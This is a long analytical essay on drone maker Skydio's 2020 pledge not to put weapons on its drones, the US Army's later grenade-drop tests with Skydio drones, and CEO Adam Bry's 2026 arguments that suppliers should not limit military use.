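# Skydio's statements on ethics, weapons and autonomous military drones

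## July 2020: what Skydio promised as it began selling to the military

Skydio, an American company, makes small drones that can fly without a pilot at the controls and sells them to power companies, police and fire departments, and armed forces. Adam Bry, its co-founder and chief executive, told a House committee that it was the largest manufacturer of small drones outside China (*Statement of Adam Bry*, 2024). On July 13, 2020, Skydio announced its first drone for military buyers and a set of principles that included a promise not to put weapons on its drones. American soldiers have since dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone, according to the trade site DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026), and Bry now argues that it is not the company's place to stop them. Whether this breaks the 2020 promise depends on one sentence and on how Bry explained it at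 the time.

Bry, Abraham Bachrach and Matt Donahoe founded Skydio in 2014. According to U.S. Congress' *Adam Bry Biography* (2021), Bry was a national champion in radio-controlled aerobatics at 16 and later, as a graduate student at MIT, turned much of his knowledge as a pilot into software. DroneXL (2026) reported that he and Bachrach worked at MIT on flight without GPS, then on Google's delivery-drone project, Project Wing. DJI, the Chinese company that dominated the consumer market, became interested in buying Skydio almost immediately. The founders visited Shenzhen and decided not to sell.

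Skydio's first product, the R1 of 2018, was a $2,500 camera drone for people who could not fly one. It could follow and film a mountain biker down a wooded trail while steering itself around the trees. The Skydio 2 lowered the price to $999 in 2019. Statt judged in *Autonomous drone maker Skydio shifts to military and enterprise* that it still could not match the precision of a DJI drone under manual control. Skydio assembled its drones in California, which was an advantage in Washington because some federal agencies had grounded their DJI fleets over fears of Chinese espionage.

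### What autonomous flight decides

The X2, the drone Skydio announced in July 2020, has six navigation cameras that cover every direction. Onboard software uses their images to detect objects, predict where moving ones will go, and steer around them in real time, with or without GPS. In a mode for close inspection, the drone can work half a meter from an obstacle, according to McNabb (2020), in *Skydio’s X2 Drones*. Additional programs, which Skydio called skills, handle whole jobs. One maps a bridge or a house and then takes photographs that a computer can stitch into a 3D scan.

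In all of this the software controls how the drone flies, while a person still decides which bridge to scan, which cyclist to follow and what to do with the pictures. In *Skydio Mission and Responsible Use Principles*, the blog post that accompanied the announcement, Bry explained that even this limited handover mattered commercially because a manual drone occupies a skilled pilot for the whole flight, so an organization can only use as many drones as it has pilots to spare. He was still making the case in August 2026, when Lawrence (2026) reported in *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* his view that police could expand their drone programs without adding one operator for every aircraft.

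A fully autonomous lethal weapon selects a target and attacks it without a person deciding on the attack. None of the features that Skydio announced in 2020 does that, but software that can detect a person, predict where they will go and keep them in view performs some of the functions that such a weapon would need. Holybro's *Code of Conduct*, the sales policy of a company that makes drone parts, counts systems for identifying or localizing targets as weapon systems in their own right, whereas Skydio set a different limit.

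### One aircraft for inspectors and soldiers

Skydio announced its X2 drone and a $100 million funding round on the same day as its principles. Next47, the venture firm of the German manufacturer Siemens, led the round, which brought Skydio's total funding to $170 million (Skydio, 2020). The X2 had folding arms, a thermal camera and up to 35 minutes of flight time, and came in two versions. Skydio built the X2D to the US Army's requirements for short-range reconnaissance, which means finding out what is over the next hill or behind the next building. The X2E was for companies, first responders and civilian agencies.

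Bry told McNabb that civilian and government customers had turned out to want much the same things, and that this drove the design. The X2 was therefore dual-use in that a drone good enough to inspect a power station was also good enough, in a different configuration, for an infantry unit.

The military was already a customer. McNabb, citing Forbes, reported that Skydio had contracts worth $3 million with the Army and $1.5 million with the Air Force, and the Defense Department had announced a $4 million investment in the company the weekend before. Janes (2020) reported that on August 20 the Pentagon chose Skydio as one of five suppliers of trusted small drones for the federal government.

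Bry presented all this as part of the company's purpose. His post listed battlefield intelligence for the militaries of "free countries" as a benefit alongside infrastructure inspection and emergency calls. He argued that accurate, real-time intelligence makes the world safer for soldiers and civilians in harm's way.

### The principles, clause by clause

Skydio set out its Engagement and Responsible Use Principles in nine short clauses. Most of the verbs are soft, such as consider, promote, engage and seek. Only two clauses begin with a refusal, one to sell to repressive regimes and the other to put weapons on its drones.

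In the clause on public agencies, Skydio mostly argued for working with them. It promised "responsible engagement" with public-sector customers in the United States and other free societies. It reasoned that serving such governments generally does good, and that the country and the world would be worse off if leading technology companies refused. The clause does not limit what an agency may do with its drones.

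The clause on repressive regimes limits who may buy, but Skydio did not define the term or name any country. Holybro lists the embargoed places it will not sell to, including Iran, North Korea, Russia and Belarus. A government can repress its people without being under embargo, so Skydio's clause may cover more governments than Holybro's list, but outsiders cannot tell which ones. Skydio also promised "appropriate measures" if its drones fell into the wrong hands and did harm, but did not describe those measures.

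In the clause on weapons, Skydio wrote, "We will not put weapons on our drones." It also promised to "oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons systems," adding that its own development aims at full automation but that lethal weapons should not be fully automated. The first promise covers Skydio's own products, and a photograph could show a breach of it. Skydio can keep the second, which covers everyone's weapons, by arguing against fully autonomous ones in public or before lawmakers.

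The word "fully" also limits what Skydio opposed. Its opposition doesn't cover a weapon that waits for a person to approve each attack, no matter how much of the flying and searching its software does. It also doesn't cover a reconnaissance drone that finds a target for someone else's artillery, because the drone carries no weapon and attacks nothing itself.

Two clauses concern the staff. Skydio wanted its employees to know the customers they served, including their failures, "even when painful." It also said it would try to accommodate employees' preferences about which projects to work on, after reminding them that a small company has to work as a unified team. An engineer who disliked the idea of the X2D could therefore ask for other work, but the clause gave no right to refuse an assignment and no say over what colleagues built.

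Skydio's principles addressed customers' behavior in a clause saying that its sales, training and support would emphasize responsible use while "anticipating and countering misuse." *Skydio's Public Safety Commitment to the Responsible Use of Drones*, by Brendan Groves, gave an early idea of what this meant in practice. Groves, who had led the Justice Department's drone program before becoming Skydio's head of policy, wrote that the principles were "more than words on a page." He cited guidelines for police and fire departments that Skydio had helped an association of first responders write. Skydio would teach the guidelines in its training and encourage customers to adopt them, but would not require them to do so.

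### Who decides what counts as misuse

Bry based the principles on the beliefs that companies have a responsibility to confront the potential misuse of their products, and that private industry should not be "the final arbiter of appropriate conduct," because governments of free societies have a critical role. He quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on the need for "a mixture of self-regulation and government action."

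The tenets agree on most kinds of misuse. If a stalker follows someone with a drone, for example, both the manufacturer and the law oppose it. But the tenets can conflict when the customer is the government of a free society. If its army fits a grenade to a reconnaissance drone, a company that intends to confront misuse must first decide whether this is misuse, and according to Bry, that government has the final say.

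At least two arguments could resolve this conflict. The first relies on the word "final." A manufacturer that declines to sell or support something leaves the government free to buy elsewhere or to legislate, so its refusal does not make it the final arbiter. The second holds Skydio responsible for its own conduct and elected governments responsible for what their armies do. Bry's post contains neither argument. The weapons clause fits the second fairly well because it is a promise about the company's own conduct, but a reader who took the duty to confront misuse seriously could reasonably expect more.

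Bry encouraged that expectation in an interview with The Verge on the day of the announcement. Hollister reported in *Skydio says it’s not pivoting away from consumer drones* that Bry ruled out working with any company that intended to put "weapons on its drones." This goes further than the written clause, but how much further is unclear, because the sentence is Hollister's paraphrase and "its drones" could mean Skydio's drones or the other company's. If it means the other company's, Bry was also ruling out deals in which an arms maker uses Skydio's software on its own aircraft, which the written promise about "our drones" does not cover. Either way, he was talking about companies, and the article includes nothing from him about an army that buys Skydio drones and arms them itself.

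He also told Hollister that drones belong in emergency response and not in "active surveillance," and that Skydio did not ship products and then disclaim responsibility for them. Hollister had doubts. Skydio was already working with the police in Chula Vista, California, and he was unsure how the company would know if someone used its drones to watch protesters. The same problem applies to weapons, since Skydio cannot stop a customer from arming a drone unless it finds out.

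### Three readings of the weapons promise

"We will not put weapons on our drones" could mean that Skydio will not fit weapons itself, that it will not help others fit them, or that it will stop its customers from fitting them. The first would require very little of Skydio, while the second would require it to turn away partners and some paid engineering work. The third would be the most demanding, because Skydio would have to write a ban into its contracts, watch for breaches and act on them, even if the customer were the US Army.

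The text supports only the narrowest of these, since the clause covers what "we" "put" and doesn't mention customers. The refusal to help others comes from Bry's remark to The Verge and covers companies. The idea that Skydio would stop its customers has at best indirect support, from the promise to counter misuse, the tenet about confronting it, and the remark about washing one's hands. This support depends on treating an army's weapon as misuse, and Skydio did not say in the principles that it would.

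Other companies have written rules that bind their customers. Motorola Solutions' *Drone Addendum* (2025), the contract terms under which it supplies drones, requires the customer to ensure that nobody modifies the drones to weaponize them. Holybro refuses to sell to buyers who intend to build its products into weapons or military drones, so under its own rule it could not knowingly supply parts for the X2D.

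Skydio's *Enterprise Terms of Sale* (2020), dated six weeks after the principles, barred customers from using its drones in "any hazardous activity likely to result in death or injury," which would seem to include dropping a grenade. Skydio could end its agreement with a customer who broke the terms, and the drone's software could check in over the internet and shut itself off, so on paper the company could act against a commercial customer who armed a drone. But the ban appears in a long list of ordinary restrictions, next to one on publishing benchmark data, and looks more like protection against lawsuits than a policy on weapons. Skydio's current terms exempt "duly authorized governmental actions" from the duty to use its products only as the terms allow, so such a ban would do little to restrict an army.

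Few people outside the company would have read the contracts. They would have seen The Verge's headline that Skydio "won't weaponize its self-flying tech," and most would not have asked who would be fitting the weapons. Employees had the same reason to take the promise broadly, and some apparently did. According to DroneXL, people inside Skydio called for the Army's experiments with grenades to be shut down. The site described the tests as exactly what the principle had ruled out. That goes further than the principle's wording, which is about what Skydio does, because the Army ran the tests. But it is a fair account of what people had understood, and Bry conceded in June 2026 that the company's earlier statements had led people to believe it would keep weapons off its drones.

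Skydio's principles page was still online on November 25, 2026, and still included the promise about weapons. It had no note explaining which of the three meanings the company intends.

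## 2021 to 2025: defense sales, Ukraine and grenades dropped from Skydio drones

When Skydio promised not to put weapons on its drones, the Army had not yet chosen any of them for regular service. Over the next five years, the Army became the company's largest customer, Ukraine flew Skydio drones in its war with Russia, and American soldiers began dropping live grenades from them.

### The Army's reconnaissance drone

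Skydio had built the X2D for the Army's Short Range Reconnaissance program, which gives small drones to platoons. After the Army tested several companies' prototypes, including in a trial with soldiers, Skydio announced that it would continue with the X2D. According to DroneXL's *Tucson Launches 911 Drones Modeled to Beat Officers 91% of the Time*, the Army selected the drone for the program's first round of purchases in 2022 and named it the RQ-28A.

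Skydio stopped making consumer drones in 2023. Bry explained why three years later in The Verge's interview *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*. He said he had loved the consumer product, but a company that small could not be great at serving both hobbyists and institutions, and he thought serving institutions offered more chance to do good. DroneXL suspected that Skydio left the consumer market because it had to compete with DJI on price there, whereas the law often requires public agencies and the military to buy American. Both explanations may be true. After leaving the consumer market, Skydio depended on utilities, police forces and armies.

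The X2D's successor, the X10D, won a place in the program's second round. The Army began issuing it in April 2025 in response to an urgent request. According to Skydio's announcement, *Skydio Delivers the 1st Systems for Tranche 2 of the US Army* (ASDNews, 2025), the first delivery was hundreds of drones for a unit about to deploy. Bry said they shipped within five days. The Army ordered more in December 2025. In March 2026 it ordered over 2,500 for more than $52 million, or roughly $20,000 each. DroneXL called this the Army's largest-ever purchase of small drones from a single company. Skydio (2026) described a $50 million Army contract for 3,000 drones, which is probably the same order with rounded figures.

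By mid-2024 Skydio's drones were also part of a similar Marine Corps program, and Spain later signed a contract worth 18 million euros to buy them. In November 2025, Skydio (2025) announced two Air Force contracts, each worth millions of dollars, to supply bomb-disposal teams and Tactical Air Control Parties, the airmen who direct air strikes for troops on the ground.

Bry told podcast host Shawn Ryan in December 2025 that the Army had historically been Skydio's biggest single customer but that big cities were catching up, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2025). Six months later, he told The Verge that defense sales were growing very quickly but were a shrinking share of the business because other sales were growing faster.

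The armed forces bought these drones for their cameras. The U.S. Army's *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems* (2025) gives their purpose as "reconnaissance, surveillance, and target acquisition." Target acquisition means locating a target so that someone can attack it, and the Army listed "precise fires" among the things the drones enable. The 2020 principles allow all of this, but it means Skydio's drones were helping soldiers kill people well before anyone attached a grenade to one.

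### Ukraine and the kill chain

Skydio sent its first donated drones to Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022. Within weeks it had given away hundreds and was calling large business customers to say their orders would be late because the drones were going to Kyiv. The US government later bought most of the drones Skydio supplied. In written testimony to a House committee in June 2024, Bry said the company had deployed more small dual-use drones to Ukraine than any other manufacturer outside China. Its staff had made at least 23 trips there, and its engineers had translated the controller software into Ukrainian.

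The war also made autonomous flight a way to cope with jamming. Russian forces jam both GPS and the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that relies on either may be lost, while one that navigates with its own cameras can keep flying. Bry's student work at MIT had produced an aircraft that could navigate a parking garage, and he told the committee that he could only have imagined the technology one day helping to defend a democracy. He said that the X10 had passed demanding jamming tests in Ukraine, and that Ukraine had then asked for thousands.

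Bry wrote that on the battlefield, small dual-use drones "form the cornerstone of the kill chain," the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Soldiers in Ukraine generally fired artillery, launched armed drones or advanced only after a drone had shown them what was there. He asked Congress to stockpile reconnaissance drones much as it stockpiles munitions.

He did not propose arming them. He argued that Ukraine already made excellent attack drones but lacked a domestic supply of small reconnaissance drones to replace the Chinese ones it depended on. Skydio's drones would find targets, and the Ukrainians would hit them with their own weapons. This fits the wording of the 2020 promise, but the original post talked about intelligence keeping soldiers and civilians safe, and its readers might not have expected Skydio's drones to have a central role in attacks.

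Skydio also trained war crimes prosecutors in Ukraine to make digital models of bombed sites. Bry said the prosecutors had used its drones at more than 100 sites and in over 60 criminal cases.

### Grenades in 2023 and at Grafenwoehr

American soldiers had turned a Skydio drone into a weapon 16 months before that testimony. On February 22–24, 2023, soldiers of the 82nd and 101st Airborne Divisions worked with Army engineers to drop live grenades from an RQ-28A, the Army's version of the X2D. The U.S. Army's *Modernizing the fight from above* describes the test as the first time Army personnel had dropped live grenades from a drone. The engineers made the device that held the grenades, and Specialist Brandon Brooks, a cavalry scout, controlled the release. A Canadian general serving with the American corps said they were seeing the same thing in Ukraine.

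The better-known test took place on June 25, 2025, at Grafenwoehr, a large US Army training area in Bavaria. The fullest account is the Army's own article, *Soldiers test sUAS-borne live-fire grenade drops* (Justinger, 2025). Soldiers from the 278th Armored Cavalry Regiment and the 173rd Airborne Brigade attached a grenade dropper called Audible to a Skydio X10D. The dropper was developed by the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command, which designs equipment for soldiers. First Lieutenant David Baker prepared the live grenade, an ordinary M67 of the kind American soldiers carry in combat, and Specialist Michael Fish flew the drone. The soldiers had practiced with inert grenades first. Later that day, the 173rd dropped another live grenade using a device that originated within the brigade.

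Justinger names the soldiers at the controls but not who gave the release command. DroneXL reported that a human operator was involved in the release, and nothing in the Army's account suggests that software chose the target. So although the test put a weapon on a Skydio drone, it did not involve a fully autonomous lethal weapon, the kind Skydio had promised to oppose.

Skydio's part in the event seems to have been small. The Army credits its own engineers with the dropper and several of its units with the planning and flying, and it names no Skydio employee. One of the safety measures, which the German defense ministry approved, was the drone's geofence, a software boundary meant to keep it inside a set area. The geofence was a feature of the product the soldiers had bought, so their use of it does not show that anyone at Skydio helped them.

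The Army presented the June drop as the first by its conventional forces. In July it posted a video of the drop, drew mockery and deleted the post. TWZ's *Army Touting Grenade Dropping Drone Shows Just How Alarmingly Behind The Curve* (2025) criticized the Army for being years late. The Islamic State had dropped munitions from drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and the Army itself had done so with a Skydio drone in 2023. The article did not mention Skydio's promise.

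In September, an Army team at Grafenwoehr dropped 117 live grenades from an X10D over four days to test whether an improved version of the dropper was reliable enough for battle, according to *JMTG-U UAV Innovation Team Tests Grenade Delivery System* (Le, 2025). Baker said a soldier can throw a grenade about 30 meters, while a drone could deliver one at 1,000 meters or more.

By then the Army was developing a weapon for ordinary infantry units, so the tests were hard to describe as a stunt. Skydio's drone carried the weapon for the time being, but the Army had not committed to that drone. Justinger reported plans to test Audible on other models over the summer, so the Army might well have continued without Skydio.

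### What Bry said in public

Bry confirmed in a 2026 interview that Skydio knew about the Army's experiments and that its staff argued over whether to stop them. He did not say when they argued. The Army had named Skydio in its public account of the 2023 test, so the company had reason to know about the experiments more than two years before the Grafenwoehr test. Bry's interview is Skydio's only known comment on the tests.

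Bry testified to Congress in 2021, on what Ryan's introduction to the podcast called the role of autonomous drones in national security, and again in June 2024. His 15-page statement in 2024 covered combat in Ukraine in some detail but did not mention the promise about weapons or the Army's grenades. The hearing was about competition with China, and no rule required him to raise either. But he was asking Congress to give every soldier access to autonomous drones, and lawmakers could reasonably have wanted to know whether his company objected to soldiers arming them.

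In his testimony, Bry anticipated that one person would command dozens or even hundreds of drones, which Skydio was working on in a Pentagon program called Artificial Intelligence for Small Unit Maneuver. He described the operator's job as distributing "intent" across many machines, so that the person would decide what the drones should achieve and the software would work out how. For reconnaissance, this is a larger version of asking a drone to scan a bridge. Bry didn't discuss the implications of arming some of the drones. One person can't closely watch 100 armed drones, so whether that person really decided on every attack would depend on how the software presented the choice.

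In August 2024, Bry came closer to addressing the second half of the weapons clause. Asked in Axios' *Skydio CEO* when robots alone would fight wars, he answered, "Never." He believed that human intent, empathy and judgment would remain essential to ethical conflict even with artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He also said he had visited Ukraine twice that year and was hiring a team there.

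This commits Skydio to less than the 2020 opposition to fully autonomous lethal weapons did, though the two sound similar. Bry was predicting that people would always have a part in war, which would still be true if a general commanded a war in which some weapons picked their own targets. He also did not repeat the promise to keep weapons off Skydio's drones.

Bry brought the R10, a small indoor drone meant mainly for police, to Ryan's podcast in December 2025, less than three months after the 117 grenades. Ryan asked whether he could put a gun on it. Bry replied that it was illegal in the United States to put any weapon on a drone and fly it in civilian airspace. He then suggested that Ryan talk to Axon, which makes the Taser, about fitting one.

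The exchange was joking, and it would be unfair to treat it as a statement of policy. But Bry answered Ryan by citing a legal rule, even though Skydio's website still had a promise that would have answered him directly. The rule concerns civilian airspace and does not explain what Skydio would do about an army on its own training range. The remark about Axon also suggests that Bry did not think the company's promise ruled out every weapon, at least if somebody else supplied it.

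Later in the conversation Bry said that there was "really no substitute for human judgment." He was talking about police dispatch, where a person reads the details of an emergency call and decides whether to send a drone. Even there he expected software to take over some of the decision. Skydio might one day let customers launch a drone automatically when a caller used words such as "shots fired," and people would then watch the video and decide what to do next. Because that drone only carries a camera, a mistaken launch does little harm, so Bry's reassurance about human judgment doesn't automatically apply to a drone carrying a grenade.

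### Did the grenade tests break the promise?

If the promise meant only that Skydio itself would not put weapons on its drones, the company kept it. In both 2023 and 2025, the Army designed the devices, and at Grafenwoehr soldiers attached them, loaded them and flew the drones.

It is harder to tell whether Skydio helped. The best evidence is a product announcement that DroneLife (2025) dates to March 2025. Skydio released a technical specification that lets outside developers build their own attachments for the X10D. It gave five examples of attachments, the first of which was "Payload Delivery and Dropper devices." Ryan Reading, the company's vice president of engineering, said that the US military and its allies could now adapt the drone to their missions. Skydio also offers its own dropper, which Skydio's *Customize X10 and X10D for your mission needs* describes as a way to release payloads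 "above targeted areas."

A dropper can be used for purposes other than attack. DroneDJ interpreted the announcement as being about delivering essential supplies in combat zones, and the two partners that Skydio named had tested communications equipment. There is also no evidence that the Army's engineers used the specification for Audible, and they had managed without it in 2023, before it existed.

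On the other hand, Skydio invited military customers to build droppers two years after the Army had publicly used one to drop live grenades from a Skydio drone. The company had good reason to expect that some of the new droppers would carry munitions, and its announcement didn't exclude weapons. Nothing shows that Skydio helped in the narrow sense of working on a particular weapon. But it probably made the job easier for a customer already known to be arming the drones, and if that counts as help, Skydio broke its promise.

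Bry's remark to The Verge in 2020 concerned only companies, so it does not settle the question. Still, it would be odd to turn away a weapons manufacturer while supplying an army that puts weapons on the drones itself. Skydio could answer that an elected government controls the army, which fits the principle that governments should have the final say. But that would mean Skydio objected only to private companies putting weapons on its drones, not to the weapons themselves, and few readers of the 2020 promise would have guessed that.

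If Skydio promised to stop its customers from arming its drones, the tests broke that promise. Skydio may not have been able to physically prevent the Army from attaching a dropper to a drone the Army owned, but it could have objected in public, asked for a ban in the next contract or declined to sell more. There is no sign that it did any of these. The Army placed its record order for X10Ds six months after dropping 117 grenades from one.

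## June 2026: Adam Bry argues against company limits on military use

In an episode of The Verge's podcast *Decoder* released on June 15, 2026, three months after the Army's record order, Bry explained why he was not trying to stop soldiers from arming Skydio's drones. Near the end of the interview, the host, Nilay Patel, mentioned that the AI company Anthropic had set firm limits on military use of its models, and he asked whether Skydio had told the military that it would not allow certain uses.

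"This is an area where I've gotten some things wrong," Bry answered. He said Skydio had made statements that gave people inside and outside the company the false impression that it would prevent the military from putting weapons on its drones. He did not specify the statements. He also did not say that Skydio had broken a promise or that it would now fit weapons itself.

Patel asked whether making hardware put Skydio in a different position from Anthropic. Bry said it did not, and gave the Army's grenade droppers as an example of Skydio facing the same question. Some employees had wanted to shut the experiments down. Bry agreed that the grenade droppers were a "visceral example" of the military trying to turn his product into a lethal device, but did not think the decision belonged to Skydio. He did not say how many people had objected or how the company settled the argument.

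Bry had said earlier that one exceptional person can change the course of a business. Patel later returned to the subject of employees and asked how a company of about 1,000 people recruits such talent when some candidates do not want to help kill anyone. Patel noted that Google is big enough to lose a few people over its government work. Bry replied that debate was healthy and that opinion within Skydio was quite diverse. He said many employees had worried when the company began working with the military and the police in the summer of 2020, but almost all of them had since come to see the work as positive.

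Bry said he had seen this change most clearly in public safety, so it is weak evidence of what employees think of grenades. An engineer may come to support drones that find missing people but still object to drones that drop explosives. Employees who never changed their minds may also have left, and Bry gave no figures on departures.

### Soldiers answer to elected leaders

Bry's main argument was that soldiers are best placed to decide which tools to use and how, because they risk their lives and ultimately answer to elected leaders. He concluded that a supplier may give its opinion but should leave the decision to them.

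Bry asked listeners to imagine a soldier in a trench. That soldier takes the risk, but the people who answer to voters are the president and Congress, who are not in the trench. The soldier's risk explains why he wants an effective weapon, but it gives him no special authority over what happens to the people underneath the drone, some of whom may be civilians. The appeal to elections is stronger, because voters can remove a government for the way its army fights but have no such power over a drone company.

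But a government can have the right to decide what its army does without having a right to any particular company's help. Bry's argument depends on the further premise that a company overrules the government when it declines a job, which he did not defend.

Skydio tries to influence what elected governments decide on other matters. DroneXL reported that Bry had acknowledged a lobbying team that works on customers' budgets and on regulation, and that the company had spent years pushing for restrictions on DJI. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which approves radio equipment, blocked new DJI products from the American market. Trying to persuade the government is normal in a democracy, and Bry said that Skydio's voice matters in the debate over weapons. His argument is therefore no reason for Skydio to stay quiet about how the Army should use armed drones.

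Bry was also more specific about how the public controls the police than about how it controls the military. He said that city councils approve police contracts, voters elect sheriffs, and Skydio offers a public dashboard that shows where each drone flew and what area its camera covered. For the military, he mentioned elected leaders and the Pentagon's policy staff. Armies have good reasons for secrecy, but it means voters know much less about the decisions they are supposed to judge.

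Patel had already raised a harder case, in which a president sends troops into American cities. Bry replied that communities had debated license plate cameras at city council meetings and sometimes removed them. His reply addresses concerns about local police but not about troops, because city councils don't approve the Army's contracts.

### Engineers far from the battlefield

Bry also argued that people in Silicon Valley offices are poorly placed to judge weapons. He said they know the technology and easily assume that they are very smart and that a use that seems evil to them should be banned. He called it "dangerously misguided" for them to write such bans, because they do not face the choices that soldiers face.

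Bry is probably right about tactics. An engineer in California has no good way of knowing whether a platoon should drop a grenade into a trench or send people in to clear it. But engineers know things that soldiers don't, such as how often the software loses the person it is following or mistakes one person for another. Anyone deciding whether to let that software aim a weapon would need this information, and the people who built it are the most likely to have it. Skydio's staff had also traveled to Ukraine often, which makes them less remote than Bry suggested.

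The Pentagon's policy staff, whom Bry praised as brilliant people who sit around thinking about these questions, work in offices, as the engineers do. He conceded that the staff would not get everything right. If both the military and the manufacturer can be wrong, requiring both to approve a weapon will prevent some wrongful killings but also deny soldiers some weapons they should have. The engineers' distance from the front does not settle which mistake is worse, because that depends on the weapon.

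Skydio's 2020 opposition to fully autonomous lethal weapons rests on the view that a person should make the decision to kill, which someone can hold without any knowledge of the battlefield. Bry did not withdraw that view in the interview, but his argument, taken literally, would also let the military decide whether a person must make that decision.

### Adverse selection

Bry applied the economic term "adverse selection" to limits on use. The term describes an offer whose terms attract the wrong customers, as when health insurance at a single price appeals most to people who are already sick. If Skydio banned arming its drones, he reasoned, the US military would probably obey because it has lawyers, perhaps by not buying the drones at all. Adversaries and terrorists would buy or hack the drones and ignore the ban. By his reasoning, the company would restrain only the responsible buyers and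 usually end up "on the wrong side of moral questions."

This is his most interesting argument, and the facts in it are plausible. Terms of service will not stop a terrorist. But Bry also said in the interview that America's adversaries will be flying Chinese drones in a war, so Skydio's terms hardly affect them. The Islamic State was dropping munitions from drones years before Skydio had a military product. That leaves a more familiar argument against holding back when an enemy will not. Its strength depends on how much the Army would lose by holding back and whether it could get the same capability from another supplier.

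The argument also depends on the use being good when the right people do it. If arming a small drone is legitimate, a ban that only the US Army obeys does harm. But if a use is wrong even for a decent army, such as spying on its own country's population, a ban that only decent armies obey still prevents some of that wrong. Bry's premise that the military would probably comply is a reason to think that a company's limits can work. We can't use adverse selection to decide whether a use is acceptable, and we have to decide that before we can know whether Skydio should limit it.

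Almost any rule would fail Bry's test. Countries that signed the treaty banning chemical weapons restricted their own armies knowing that others might cheat. They did so because they thought the weapons were bad enough and because they could inspect one another and punish violations. Skydio has much weaker means of enforcement, but it chooses its buyers, and its 2020 terms provided for drones that could shut themselves off.

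### Allowing a weapon and building one

When Bry said it was not Skydio's place to decide, Patel interrupted and distinguished deciding to use a weapon from deciding to build it. He said that if the military gave Skydio a purchase order for a grenade dropper, the company could choose whether to fill it. Skydio could also announce, he said, that its drones will never identify a person, target them and fire.

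Patel had asked about work that Skydio might decline to do. Bry instead argued from adverse selection, and talked about terms of service and features that would stop customers from using their drones as they wanted. An adversary can break a contract or hack a safeguard, but it cannot steal a targeting program that nobody has written. If bad actors will buy or hack what they want, as Bry assumes, the risk of theft is a reason for Skydio to be careful about what it builds.

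The US military also wouldn't have to stop working with Skydio if the company declined to make weapons but put no conditions on its reconnaissance drones, because the Army's lawyers would have no conditions to comply with. Read literally, this is what Skydio promised in 2020. The adverse selection argument applies to the broader promise people thought Skydio had made, but it doesn't apply to the one Skydio wrote down.

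Bry did not say whether Skydio would turn down the purchase order. The closest he came was a remark a few minutes earlier that Skydio focuses on making its products great at certain things and is "less focused" on others. He had described those products as flying sensor platforms. This suggests that Skydio is not currently trying to become a weapons maker, but a company can change its focus if a better opportunity comes along.

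### The refusal to sell to repressive regimes

In the interview, Bry did not mention the other outright refusal in the 2020 principles, to sell to repressive regimes. His argument from democratic accountability does not support selling drones to a dictator. Adverse selection does not count against the refusal either, because the policy would not drive away responsible customers. A dictator might still get a Skydio drone through a reseller or buy a Chinese one.

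Bry's point about engineers in distant offices is harder to reconcile with the clause on repressive governments. Skydio has to decide which foreign governments are repressive, which is the kind of moral judgment he said Silicon Valley makes badly. It could follow US sanctions and export rules, but then the clause would add nothing to the law. If it turns away any government that the law would let it supply, it is setting its own limit from an office in California. If Skydio trusts itself to judge governments, it can hardly claim to be unfit to judge particular uses of its own drones, which it knows far more about.

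### What a refusal would cost

If Skydio had refused in the case of the grenades, the Army would probably have lost little, since it had its own droppers and other drones to try them on. The soldier in Bry's trench would have been worse off only to the extent that Skydio's drone was better than the next one available. When the Army loses little from a refusal, the refusal also achieves little beyond keeping Skydio uninvolved. The difference between the drones might be large where the enemy jams GPS and radio, but then a refusal would also do more to limit the use of such weapons.

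Soldiers would lose more if the Army responded to a ban by giving up the drones altogether, since platoons would also lose their reconnaissance. Anthropic's experience suggests that the Pentagon may go further. Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful use" of its models and insisted on prohibiting their use for mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The government labeled it a supply chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the label 2–1 in September, though a judge in California had found a parallel measure illegal (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted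 that the full court would rehear the case.

The label allows the Pentagon to bar Anthropic's products from all Defense Department work, so the company stood to lose much more than the business it had refused. Skydio would have had reason to fear something similar if it had tried to forbid the Army from arming drones the Army already owned, but less reason if it had quietly declined to make droppers.

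Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, has set a limit of this kind. In October 2022, the company and five other robot makers signed an open letter, *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*. They pledged not to arm their robots, not to support others in doing so, and to review customers' intended uses where they could. They also said they did not object to the existing technologies that countries use to defend themselves. So a company can refuse to arm its own products without claiming to know better than the military whether a war needs weapons.

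The signatories also feared that people would lose trust in general-purpose robots if they saw them carrying weapons, and would stop accepting the useful ones. Bry doesn't address this concern in any of his three arguments, though it should matter to a company that flies drones over cities for the police. He told Patel that five years earlier he had expected public resistance to be one of the main barriers to police drones, but that it hadn't been, and communities often asked for them. Those communities may feel differently if they come to associate Skydio's drones with grenades.

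### DroneXL's criticism

Three days after the interview, DroneXL accepted that adverse selection is a real problem but wrote that Bry's argument "happens to clear away every constraint" on what a defense contractor might build. It considered his position both defensible and self-serving.

Bry benefits from his argument, which does not make it wrong but is a good reason to check its steps. His answer to Patel about building weapons does not hold up well. "Every constraint" is slightly too broad, because nothing Bry said would justify selling to a dictatorship. The description is accurate for sales to the US military, because Bry named no weapon that Skydio would refuse to build for it.

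Skydio does not seem to have badly needed the Army's money. Defense was already a shrinking share of its business, and Bry told Patel that he expected work such as inspecting power grids and roads to become the largest part. In November 2026, Axon, the Taser maker, invested $1.2 billion in Skydio (Page, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*). That is more than 20 times the value of the Army's record order. This makes it easier to believe that Bry means what he says and that Skydio had a choice.

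DroneXL also complained that Skydio had left the promise on its website while its chief executive disowned it in interviews. This complaint seems right, and Bry applies the same standard to others. In the interview he criticized Flock Safety, which makes license plate cameras, because its public statements about its data had not always matched what happened to the data. Skydio could have fixed its page by adding a sentence saying that the promise does not cover what armies do with drones they have bought.

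The Army's tests conflicted only with a broader promise that many people mistakenly thought Skydio had made. DroneXL made this mistake when it called the tests "the exact thing" Skydio had promised not to do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote that Bry's attitude to armed drones was more permissive than many people had expected.

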